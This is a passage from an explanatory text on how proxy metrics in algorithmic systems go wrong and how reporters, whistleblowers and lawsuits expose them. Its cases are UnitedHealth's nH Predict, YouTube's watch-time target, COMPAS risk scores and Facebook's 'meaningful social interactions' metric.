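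The target applied to all of a case manager's patients together. If the software allots ten patients ten days each, the case manager meets the target if the patients' stays total no more than 101 days. If one patient catches pneumonia and needs 20 days, the other nine have to leave after nine days on average. A prediction that is right on average still makes a poor limit, because many patients will need longer than the average for people like them.

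The target can also make the software look accurate, because staff who get patients out on the predicted date make actual stays match the predictions. Those shortened stays could then enter the database and make later predicted stays shorter. NaviHealth told STAT that the database includes records of other Medicare Advantage members' care but would not give details, so outsiders cannot tell whether this happened.

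The case involves two proxies: past length of stay for need, and closeness to the prediction for good case management. STAT's documents are good evidence of harmful pressure from the staff target. They are much weaker evidence about the prediction, because naviHealth had published no study of the prediction's accuracy and STAT had no set of predictions to compare with patients' condition.

UnitedHealth rejected the central claim. It said that medical directors make all adverse decisions under Medicare's criteria, and that the tool is a guide for families and care providers. A spokesperson said the 1% target used company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and did not apply to individual patients' care. This reply is compatible with the documents, because a physician can sign every denial and still rarely see a request for more time if the case managers who prepare the files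 have a reason not to ask. Lynch and the others said that they sometimes did not dare to ask, and that reviewers denied most of the requests they did make.

### Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Families of patients sued UnitedHealth Group, its insurance arm and naviHealth on 14 November 2023, the day STAT published the staff targets. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article critical of insurers.

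In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims, several because federal law overrides them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith to continue. Both depend on a promise in the insurer's coverage documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide insurance claims. The plaintiffs could therefore win or lose regardless of whether length of stay is a bad measure of need.

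The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, March 2026) required UnitedHealth to produce documents, some going back to 2017, on the design goals of nH Predict, whether its makers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and what savings UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth. The magistrate judge also ordered the company to produce performance and disciplinary records for care coordinators, and its internal AI Review Board's communications about the tool. But she excluded the tool's data, rules and source code as irrelevant to the contract claims. Without those, the plaintiffs' experts cannot retrain the model on another label, as Obermeyer and colleagues did in their study, so a trial may establish how staff used the prediction without examining its quality.

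Progress in the case has been slow. The companies asked for another month to produce the documents, citing the volume and complexity of records spanning nearly a decade, and the judge moved the deadline to 29 April (Hilton, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*). In May the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of other members. The court expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

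Those dates may move again. On 1 September 2026 the magistrate judge extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and asked both sides to propose other new dates, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). She also let the defendants add a defence against one of the plaintiffs' arguments, that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review process they were promised. The defence relies on the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally decline to second-guess prices filed with a regulator. Three days later, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) again denied liability and stated that no class had been certified. No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced physicians' judgment.

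### YouTube's watch-time target

Ross and Herman had inside sources but could not test nH Predict, whereas the 2018 reporting on YouTube began with a former insider who tested the system from outside.

YouTube made this proxy public itself. In a 2012 post called *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time*, it told video makers that it was changing its ranking to favour videos that people kept watching over videos that attracted clicks. Clicks, the earlier proxy, had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. Watch time was meant to fix this, on the assumption that people watch for longer when they are satisfied.

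Guillaume Chaslot, an engineer who had worked on YouTube's recommendations, left Google in 2013 and later wrote a program to find out what the system was recommending. It searched for a term, opened a video from the results, recorded the videos that YouTube listed as "up next", and then followed those. It repeated this thousands of times without any viewing history, so it captured general recommendations rather than ones tailored to a particular user. Before the 2016 US presidential election, he ran it on searches for the two main candidates, Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton.

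Paul Lewis used the resulting database of about 8,000 videos in the Guardian article *'Fiction is outperforming reality'* (2018). The newspaper examined the 1,000 videos in it that YouTube recommended most often. Of these, 643 favoured one of the candidates, and 551 of the 643 favoured Trump.

YouTube strongly disagreed with the method and the conclusions. It said that the sample did not accurately represent its recommendations before the election, and that its systems reflected what people searched for, which videos existed and what viewers chose to watch. It added that since 2016 it had considered satisfaction as well as watch time, using surveys and "likes".

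Part of YouTube's reply is a serious objection. If more pro-Trump videos existed, or more people watched them, a recommender with a different target might have produced the same skew. Chaslot's data included no baseline like the chronological tweets that Milli and colleagues used for Twitter, and did not record what real people watched. But a system that amplifies whatever holds viewers' attention would also reflect their interests, so YouTube's explanation does not rule out the watch-time target as a cause. The Guardian had shown a skew in a sample of recommendations, but not what caused it.

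Public debate then moved to a larger claim, that recommendations lead ordinary viewers step by step towards extreme content. Academic audits have mostly found weaker or different effects. In *Algorithmic Extremism*, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) mapped recommendations between political channels and found that they favoured mainstream outlets over fringe ones. Like Chaslot, they collected recommendations without a user's history, which limits what either study can show about a committed viewer.

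Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2021) avoided that problem in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* by using the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. They found little sign that recommendations were systematically driving people to far-right videos. Many viewers arrived from other websites or searches, and what they watched resembled what they chose elsewhere on the web. However, browsing records cannot rule out an effect on a small group, or fully separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a preference the viewer already had.

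Two later studies used automated accounts to make that separation. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues trained 100,000 accounts on videos of different political leanings. Recommendations matched each account's politics but did not become meaningfully more extreme as the account followed them. The share from conspiracy and other problematic channels rose, most of all for accounts on the far right, but never exceeded 2.5%. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave each pair of accounts a real user's viewing history. One account then watched what that user had watched next, and the other followed only recommendations. The accounts that followed recommendations saw less partisan content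 on average, especially where the history was heavily partisan.

The original claim about the proxy is secure, because YouTube announced the proxy itself. Chaslot's finding of a skew also stands as a description of his sample, although nobody can now rerun the 2016 system. Later studies largely count against the broader claim that recommendations radicalise typical viewers. They are a less direct test of the earlier system, though, because YouTube had by then changed its targets and, from 2019, recommended less borderline content.

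None of these studies changed the watch-time target while holding the rest of the system constant, so it is still unclear whether that target caused the harm. They measured political slant and extremity. Much less attention went to whether people were glad to have watched the videos that kept them longest, which is closer to the intended goal.

### Error rates and arrests in COMPAS

ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, used a public records request to get much closer to the access an auditor would have. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues examined COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. They obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and matched those of more than 7,000 people to their later criminal records. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23%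 of White defendants as medium or high risk.

Northpointe, the seller, replied that a rating meant much the same for both groups. Of the defendants whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants did reoffend. Both sides' figures can be correct, as Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), because the quantities are linked:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

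FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags, and p is the share of the group who reoffend. PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. Suppose PPV is 60% and FNR is 40% in two groups. If p is 50% in one group and 30% in the other, their FPRs are 40% and 17%. When reoffending rates differ in this way, a score with the same PPV and FNR for both groups will wrongly flag a larger share of non-reoffenders in the group with the higher rate.

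The error rates do not show whether COMPAS uses a bad proxy. Official records count a person as reoffending only after an arrest or charge. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, then p is distorted, and so are both sides' calculations. This criticism of arrest data would apply even if the two groups' error rates were identical. ProPublica therefore found an important disparity but did not establish a proxy failure.

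ProPublica published its data and code, which let other people find a mistake. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), Barenstein reported that the newsroom had kept in its data some people who reoffended after the two-year limit. This raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45% but had little effect on the disputed error rates. Few investigations that depend on confidential documents can let readers check their work in this way.

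### Weak points in reporters' evidence

Reporters find patients through lawyers, care providers and relatives, and the patients they find tend to have suffered obvious harm. These patients' stories can establish that something happened, but not how often, and they may not involve the algorithm in question. STAT's first article described a stroke patient who waited ten days for a place in a rehabilitation hospital. UnitedHealth has since told the court in a sworn statement that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence against it. If that was also true at the time, the patient's experience is evidence about insurers' denials in general rather than about nH Predict.

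Appeals have a similar selection problem. Social media posts have repeated that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that this figure comes from the complaint and is the proportion of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals, of which 180 would succeed. The other 99,800 denials might include many thousands of mistakes, but the 90% rate cannot be applied to them because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

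Changes over time are also easy to misread. STAT reported that fast-track appeals against the ending of rehabilitation in Medicare Advantage rose from about 96,000 in 2020 to more than 227,000 in 2022, but acknowledged that enrolment had also grown and the exact cause was unclear. A Senate investigation published in October 2024 found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Denial rates are better evidence because enrolment alone does not raise them. But naviHealth brought its own reviewers and rules as well as the software, so a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the software's effect. The investigation was not entirely independent of the press, since its report cited Herman and Ross at least ten times, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists.

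The same mistake can lead people to overstate what journalism achieves. *Denied by AI*, a Goldsmith Awards page about the STAT series, credits the series with prompting federal regulators to issue new rules. But STAT's first article, in March 2023, mentions that Medicare officials had proposed rules on insurers' internal coverage criteria the previous December. The series may have influenced how regulators enforced those rules.

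Investigations that rely on insiders are limited by who will talk and what they could see. Lynch said that naviHealth had fired her for missing performance goals and filing deadlines, which gave the company an easy way to question her account. The target documents are important because they do not depend on her memory or motives. But the documents came from the part of the company that applied the predictions, and no one who had built the model appears among STAT's named sources. This helps to explain why the investigation is much stronger on the use of nH Predict than on its accuracy.

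Failures without a recognisable victim are the hardest for reporters to find. A nursing home patient receives a denial letter, has a relative who makes phone calls, and may end up before a judge. Patient B, whom a cost score ranks too low for a care programme, receives no letter and has nothing to appeal. The hospital algorithm affected far more people than most systems that reach the news, but a reporter who waited for complaints would probably have missed it. Catalogues built from news stories can inherit this gap. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, includes STAT's article on nH Predict, but it cannot include articles about failures that nobody has noticed.

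## Reading internal documents that employees disclose

The Facebook Files, a Wall Street Journal series that began in September 2021, drew on documents that came from much closer to the algorithm than STAT's evidence on nH Predict did. Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (renamed Meta in October 2021), had copied the documents before she left. They include notes on how staff chose the weights in a ranking metric, and memos about which fixes Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, would accept.

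### The metric and its weights

On 11 January 2018 Facebook began to change the ranking of its News Feed, the list of posts that people see when they open the site. Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018) reported that the feed would favour posts from friends and family and carry fewer from publishers and brands. Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, wrote in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* that the aim was to make the feed more about connecting with people. Zuckerberg said the change would strengthen relationships and improve well-being, and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. These statements give the company's own account of its goal, from before any dispute about it.

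Facebook could not observe whether a friendship had grown stronger, so it counted interactions. It called the resulting metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN article, gives the weights from an internal note of 21 December 2017, which set them for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
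| Reply to an event invitation (RSVP) | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Messages and reshares could also qualify by including a photo or video. Facebook could then multiply the points by a number that depended on the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

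The Wall Street Journal's figures differ slightly. Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that an RSVP was worth 30 points but do not date the figure. Facebook changed the metric several times, so the two reports may describe different versions.

Staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful, and learned that people cared more about who interacted with them than about how. They also studied experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. The weights were therefore based partly on what people valued and partly on what would keep them posting.

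Many respondents put a low value on having their posts reshared, which they saw as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's friends, yet a reshare with enough added text earned 30 points. Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society told CNN that the note mentioned no survey questions about what the posts or comments contained. A survey without such questions can show that people value comments, but it can't distinguish congratulations from insults.

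To rank a post, Facebook had to estimate these interactions before they happened. Mosseri explained in the January announcement that the company would predict which posts people might want to interact with their friends about, and show those higher. An explainer on recommendation algorithms from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes the general method, which is to predict how likely a user is to engage with each available post and list the posts in descending order. With several kinds of engagement, a simplified score is

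score = Σ wₖ × Pₖ

where wₖ is the number of points for interaction k and Pₖ is the probability that the user will perform it. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of writing a significant comment on it. The photo scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.5. A political insult with a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment scores 0.05 + 0.9 = 0.95. The insult ranks higher although the user is only a quarter as likely to like it, because the formula has no term for whether a comment is friendly.

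The real system was more complicated. One component, which staff called "downstream MSI", raised a post's rank if the system predicted that people would comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares.

Facebook also had a less publicised motive. Likes, comments and reshares had fallen during 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff feared that users would eventually leave, and they wanted the new metric to reverse the decline. MSI was thus a proxy for both users' well-being and the company's prospects.

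The change served the company fairly well. Hagey and Horwitz report that, in tests in August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. They also report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But Metz cites a November 2019 research note that credited MSI with raising revenue and time spent looking at News Feed during 2018. Both accounts may be right, since time on the platform and time in the feed are different measures, but the change was less of a sacrifice than Zuckerberg's announcement had suggested.

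### Signs that the metric and the goal had diverged

Part of the change worked as intended. According to one memo, users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in the summer of 2018 Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. The surveys were an independent check on the new metric, because people's opinion of their feeds does not depend on how many comments a post attracts. The press accounts do not give the size of the decline or a comparison group, so the surveys are better evidence that Facebook had a warning than that the metric caused the decline.

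In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official. He described a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care had trouble reaching people. Peretti wrote that MSI ranking was not rewarding content that led to meaningful interactions, and that his staff felt under pressure to make bad content.

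BuzzFeed had an interest in complaining, since its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. But Peretti also admitted something unflattering about his own company, which makes the email more credible. He came close to diagnosing the problem, too, by comparing posts from one publisher and naming the ranking metric as the cause.

A Facebook researcher investigated that November, in a memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?" Posts linking to BuzzFeed drew more clicks when they had more negative comments, and an examination of 13 other popular publishers and domains showed that the problem went well beyond BuzzFeed. This is a correlation, and a shocking story might attract both clicks and angry comments under any ranking system.

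Political parties also complained about the change to Facebook's algorithm. In an internal report of April 2019, two Facebook researchers recorded one Polish party's estimate that the change had led it to raise the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

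Parties have reason to blame an algorithm for their own negative campaigning, and the Polish figure is one social media team's estimate. Agreement between parties in several countries makes the incentive more plausible, but does not show how strong it is. Outside figures are also inconclusive. Hagey and Horwitz cite research by Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, which found that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about social and political debate rose by 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017. That period includes the ranking change, but the political crisis could also have caused the rise. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report which found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics, such as abortion and guns, and that the "angry" reaction dominated many pages.

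Facebook's staff had better evidence, because they could change one component of the ranking and measure the result. Data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was making angry voices louder. In early tests, reducing downstream MSI for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content. Milli and colleagues could not run this kind of experiment on Twitter from outside the company. The tests show that part of the metric was a cause of the spread of false posts, but they don't show that it caused the parties' more negative campaigning.

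### Fixes that Facebook adopted and refused

The documents allow an unusually detailed account of what the company did next.

| Proposed change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Rely less on MSI, and more on video, in countries where the metric reduced use | Facebook had identified 11 such countries by September 2018 |
| Demote "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster | A data scientist proposed this in April 2019; Facebook says it does so only in rare cases |
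| Reduce downstream MSI for civic and health posts | Facebook did this in spring 2020 |
| Extend that change to other kinds of post | Zuckerberg was open to a test in April 2020 but opposed a broad launch |
| Lower the weight of the "angry" reaction | Facebook cut it to 1.5 points, then planned to cut it to zero around October 2020 |
| Put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts | Facebook announced in August 2021 that it was expanding tests |

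Facebook responded fastest when the metric hurt usage. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and within about five months the company had a different strategy for 11 countries. The warnings about outrage and false content also began in 2018, but Facebook did not reduce downstream MSI for civic and health posts until 2020.

The most revealing document is an April 2020 memo by Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems. After presenting several proposals to Zuckerberg, she wrote, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." If MSI counts hostile comments as meaningful, any change that prevents them will lower MSI. If a fix removes a tenth of all significant comments, all of them insults, users may be happier, but MSI will fall. A company that rejects changes because they lower the proxy will therefore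 tend to reject changes that correct for the proxy's flaws.

The usual alternative was to leave the metric unchanged and demote harmful posts afterwards. According to Bloomberg's *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content*, an employee pointed out in October 2019 that the ranking system amplified some posts hundreds of times. Cutting the reach of such a post by 90% would still leave it near the top of a feed. A post amplified 300 times, for example, would keep 30 times its original reach.

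Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, told Bloomberg that the company demoted deep reshares sparingly because the demotions affected harmless posts as well as misinformation. Haugen said that Facebook would not give up reshares because they increased the amount of content on the platform. Both explanations could be true, and the published accounts do not show how much weight Facebook gave to each.

The "angry" reaction received the most publicity, and some of it was misleading. All five of Facebook's new reactions, including "love" and "haha", were worth five times as much as a like. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the Washington Post for a headline about five points for anger, which could suggest that Facebook had singled anger out. But The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* repeats a staff member's warning that the weights could produce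 more controversial content than agreeable content.

### The route to publication

About three years passed between the user surveys of summer 2018 and the Wall Street Journal's articles. During that time Facebook's staff detected the problem and diagnosed much of it, but the findings stayed inside the company.

Haugen worked on Facebook's Civic Integrity team, which dealt with harmful political content. She told Congress that the company's decision to break up the team in December 2020 felt like a betrayal. Before leaving in May 2021, she secretly copied tens of thousands of internal documents, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*. The Journal began publishing in September without naming her. In early October she identified herself in a CBS interview and then testified before the Senate.

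Her lawyers had meanwhile filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. They also gave Congress redacted copies of the documents. A consortium of 17 news organisations obtained these copies and published its own articles in October 2021. BusinessWorld's *Whistleblower says Facebook put profit before reining in hate speech* reported that some documents also went to state attorneys general.

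Until April 2022, the public mostly had to rely on reporters' choice of quotations. That month, the technology site Gizmodo began releasing the documents themselves, after academics and other outside experts had helped it review and redact them. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists them by subject and puts the whole collection at more than 1,300 documents. A Harvard group received more than 800 documents and roughly 20,000 images from an anonymous sender. It opened a searchable archive, FBarchive, in October 2023, according to GIJN's *Introducing FBarchive*. These totals differ from each other and from the figure CBS gave, so anyone describing what "the documents" contain needs to specify which collection they mean.

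Even the full releases have gaps. Gizmodo left out two parts of a series of notes explaining MSI because they contained sensitive information about the company. FBarchive hides the names of staff below top management. This protects people who had no part in the disclosure but makes it harder to judge what an author was in a position to know.

### Why the complaints addressed investors

Haugen was concerned about harm to the public, but her complaints alleged that Facebook had misled its shareholders. The law she used partly explains why. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report wrongdoing at listed companies to the SEC, and entitles them to an award if the report leads to successful enforcement. *Like. Share. Repost. Harm?*, a law review article, notes that the protections a whistleblower seeks help to determine which law applies. The SEC enforces securities law, so a complaint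 to it has to allege a breach of securities law.

Haugen's lawyer, John Tye, argued that a listed company may not lie to investors or withhold material information. Information is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor's decision. Each complaint therefore set Facebook's public statements beside its internal research. According to the legal website Just Security's summary of the complaint about MSI, Facebook told investors in 2021 that it gave priority to posts from friends and family partly to minimise the divisive content people saw. Internal researchers had written that MSI was leading publishers to post more divisive and sensational material to gain distribution.

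This approach avoided a legal obstacle. When Haugen's lawyers filed two further complaints in February 2022, Gizmodo observed that the First Amendment's protection of free speech had largely spared Facebook from costly action over the content on its platform. False statements to investors do not have the same protection. Legal experts called the February complaints "creative" in a Washington Post report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Whistleblower Alleges Facebook Misled Investors About Climate*.

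The securities-law framing left out most of what an investigator of a proxy failure wants to know. The SEC would have to decide whether Facebook's statements were false and material, but not whether MSI had harmed anyone. A company could avoid liability by telling investors about the harm and leaving the algorithm unchanged. Users who were worse off would gain nothing directly, and the argument did not cover people who did not use Facebook but lived with more hostile politics. The approach also depends on the company having studied the problem, because without internal research there is nothing to contradict its public statements.

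Facebook replied that its disclosures gave investors the information they needed. The SEC told CBS that it does not comment on whether an investigation exists.

### Meta's replies and what the documents prove

Facebook first objected that a "curated selection" from millions of documents could not support fair conclusions about the company. Ortutay (2021), in *Facebook internal documents show a company struggling to protect users*, also quotes the company's complaint that reporters were cherry-picking quotations to make complex issues look simple. This objection is strong against some claims, because Haugen chose what to copy. Nobody can use her collection to calculate how often Facebook rejected safety proposals, or what proportion of its research found benefits.

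The objection is much weaker against claims about what people at a company knew. A single authentic memo can prove that staff had raised a problem by a certain date. Stepanov's memo is good evidence that by April 2020 Zuckerberg had heard a proposal to extend the downstream MSI change, however many other documents exist. If other documents make his decision look better, Meta can publish them.

The company also argued that it was not to blame for social division. Lena Pietsch, its director of policy communications, told CBS that polarisation in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, and was falling in some countries where use of Facebook had increased. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarisation, but it does not address the narrower finding by Facebook's own staff that the ranking system rewarded divisive posts.

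The documents cannot show how large an effect those rewards had on society, because Facebook's researchers could observe what people posted and clicked on the platform but had no comparable country without Facebook. Just Security reports that internal teams projected a 30–50% fall in misinformation if the company removed the MSI model. That would be a large change to what appeared on the platform, but the projection does not measure effects on votes, violence or hostility between parties. The null results that Milli and colleagues cite from experiments on Facebook and Instagram do not settle the question either, because they leave out changes in what parties and publishers chose to post.

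A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", since Facebook had already considered likes, comments and shares in its ranking. If so, some of the harm may have begun before 2018, and comparisons of the periods before and after the change would miss it. She added that Facebook had tested versions of the metric before launch and continually refined it. The reductions in the weight of "angry" support her claim that Facebook refined the metric, and also show that the company could change the weights when it wanted to.

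Facebook also said that it had spent $13 billion on safety and had over 40,000 people working on it. This is evidence that the company did not simply ignore harm, but it does not show that the ranking target was sound. The employee who worried about demotions in 2019 was describing a system in which moderators worked against amplification that other teams had built.

None of this shows that Facebook intended the harm. James Barnes, who left the company in 2019, told the Journal that it had hoped to bring people closer together and did not understand how the change might backfire. The launch looks like a mistake made under time pressure. The refusal in 2020 to make a broad change that might reduce MSI was deliberate, because by then Zuckerberg had the proposal and staff had tested a narrower version.

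### How to judge a leaked document

A document is easiest to misuse when it is quoted out of context. Five details help readers judge how much a document can prove.

**Author.** Stepanov led a team working on the problem and briefed Zuckerberg herself, so her memo is good evidence of what he heard. It is weaker evidence of his reasons, since it gives her account of what he said. Facebook pointed out that Haugen had not worked directly on many of the problems she described. That affects the value of her opinions, but not of documents written by people who had worked on those problems.

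Figures in disclosed documents may be out of date. In December 2019 every reaction still had the same weight. By September 2020 Facebook had reduced "angry" to 1.5 points and planned to reduce it to zero. The statement that Facebook "gives anger five points" was therefore true for some years but false by the time the press published the figure.

Proposals, plans and launched changes can look alike in internal documents. Some titles in Gizmodo's list help readers tell them apart, because staff marked certain notes "[LAUNCH]" and at least one plan "WIP", for work in progress. Many other documents are discussions on Workplace, the company's internal message board, according to New America's *Meta's Missteps*. A comment there shows that an employee held a view, and perhaps that colleagues read it, but not that the company had adopted it.

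**Sample.** The survey behind the MSI weights covered 69,000 people, whereas the Polish figure came from one party. The group a percentage describes matters as much as the number of people. According to one internal slide, Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The Wall Street Journal quoted a narrower finding, that 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. If the 32% refers only to girls who already felt bad about their bodies, and half of all girls did, the share of all girls would be 16%.

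Instagram answered that, on 11 of 12 well-being issues, teenage girls who struggled with an issue said the app made it better rather than worse. This can be true even if many girls suffer, for example, if 40% report an improvement, 30% report harm and the rest notice no difference. All of the reported figures also rely on what girls believe about the app's effects, which is weaker evidence than an experiment. Meta now argues on its website that other factors matter more to teenagers' mental health, and cites a 2023 study of 17 measures in which social media was not very influential. The average effect could be small even if some teenagers come to serious harm.

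Internal documents can mix results with opinion. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe a May 2018 presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?" Its author wrote that usage drops immediately wherever Facebook turns ranking off, a result that experiments can confirm. The author also argued that ranking makes friendship less meaningful, because people can add friends whose posts they will rarely see. This is an interpretation, and colleagues disputed it in the comments. A reader who quotes only the second passage as "Facebook's research" presents a disputed opinion as a research finding.

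In a much-quoted statement from December 2019, an employee wrote of "compelling evidence" that features such as recommendations and optimising for engagement helped hate speech and misinformation to flourish. The statement is good evidence of what the employee believed and told colleagues, but using it as evidence about the algorithm requires the experiments the employee relied on.

### Do companies now write less down?

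Haugen's disclosures gave companies a reason to avoid research into their own effects, since a company that doesn't do it has less for employees to leak. Facebook had studied its effects in more detail than outsiders could, and those studies became the main evidence against it.

On 15 September 2021, the day after the Journal's article about Instagram and teenage girls, Zuckerberg emailed senior executives that recent events had made him consider changing "our approach to research and analytics around social issues". New Mexico's attorney general obtained the email in a lawsuit against Meta, and it became public in February 2026, according to a Verge article republished by Digitpatrox. In the same email, Zuckerberg said that Apple did not seem to study such problems, as 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* reports. According to Hughes and Swift (2026), in *Meta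 questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show*, further documents released in June 2026 show that he asked his managers whether the company should stop researching mental health harms.

What Meta did afterwards is disputed. Particle's *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta’s Social-Issue Research*, a brief news summary, lists options that executives discussed, including outsourcing sensitive studies, disbanding some teams and centralising access to the research. They favoured centralising access. Meta says it remains committed to transparent research. The emails show that the company considered doing less research, but not whether it did. Finding out would take a count of studies before and after 2021, or evidence from the staff who ran them.

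Centralising access could matter even if the amount of research stayed the same. Haugen could copy studies of problems she had never worked on because Facebook let staff read widely across teams. If only a small group can open a study, fewer people can disclose it, and fewer engineers will learn that the metric they are improving has a known fault.

The 2021 email also shows that caution does not always keep a document secret. Its subject line included the words "privileged and confidential", yet a court case made it public, and lawsuits have since put other Meta documents in front of juries. When executives discuss whether to keep records, they still tend to do so in writing. The greater loss would be studies that a company never begins, because there would be no findings for a whistleblower or a court to disclose.

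## Obtaining evidence through lawsuits

Haugen could disclose only documents she could open and chose to copy. A court can order a company to hand over whatever is relevant to a claim, and can make its executives answer questions about it under oath. In 2026, several suits against Meta produced evidence this way about how the company measured teenagers' use of Instagram.

### How a suit brings out documents

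Evidence can stay hidden at every stage of a US lawsuit. A company that is sued usually asks the judge to dismiss the complaint. The judge then assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether the law would offer a remedy. If the suit survives, court-ordered disclosure follows. Later the company can ask for summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves no real factual dispute for a jury.

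| Step | What it can bring out | What can keep it secret |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint and motion to dismiss | Allegations, sometimes with quotations from documents | Dismissal before any disclosure; redactions in the complaint |
| Court-ordered disclosure | Internal documents, data and sworn answers from staff | Legal privilege; rulings that material is irrelevant; orders that confine documents to the lawyers |
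| Expert access | An independent check of a model, its code or its data | Trade-secret claims; limits on what the expert may copy or publish |
| Unsealing | Documents that the parties attached to their motions | Sealing orders and redactions |
| Testimony at trial | Executives' explanations, and exhibits shown in open court | Rulings that exclude evidence; a settlement before the witness appears |
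| Verdict or settlement | A decision on liability and damages, or agreed changes to a product | A jury that gives no reasons; confidential terms |

When a company hands over documents in a lawsuit, outsiders can normally read only those that a party files or shows in court, and a judge may seal some of those. Meta, for example, says it has handed over more than 2.4 million documents in the federal litigation over social media and teenagers, according to Infobae's *Demandantes piden sancionar a Meta por usar el secreto legal* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

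The legal claim also determines which documents are relevant. In the nH Predict litigation, the plaintiffs could not get the source code because their remaining claims concerned a contract. The plaintiffs in the social media cases challenged the design of the products, which made the companies' features, targets and research relevant.

### A claim about design

K.G.M., a 20-year-old Californian called Kaley in court, brought the first of these cases to reach a jury. She said she started using YouTube at six and Instagram before its minimum age of 13. She alleged that compulsive use of both contributed to her depression, anxiety and distorted view of her body. Her suit was a bellwether, a test case that helps lawyers on both sides estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth.

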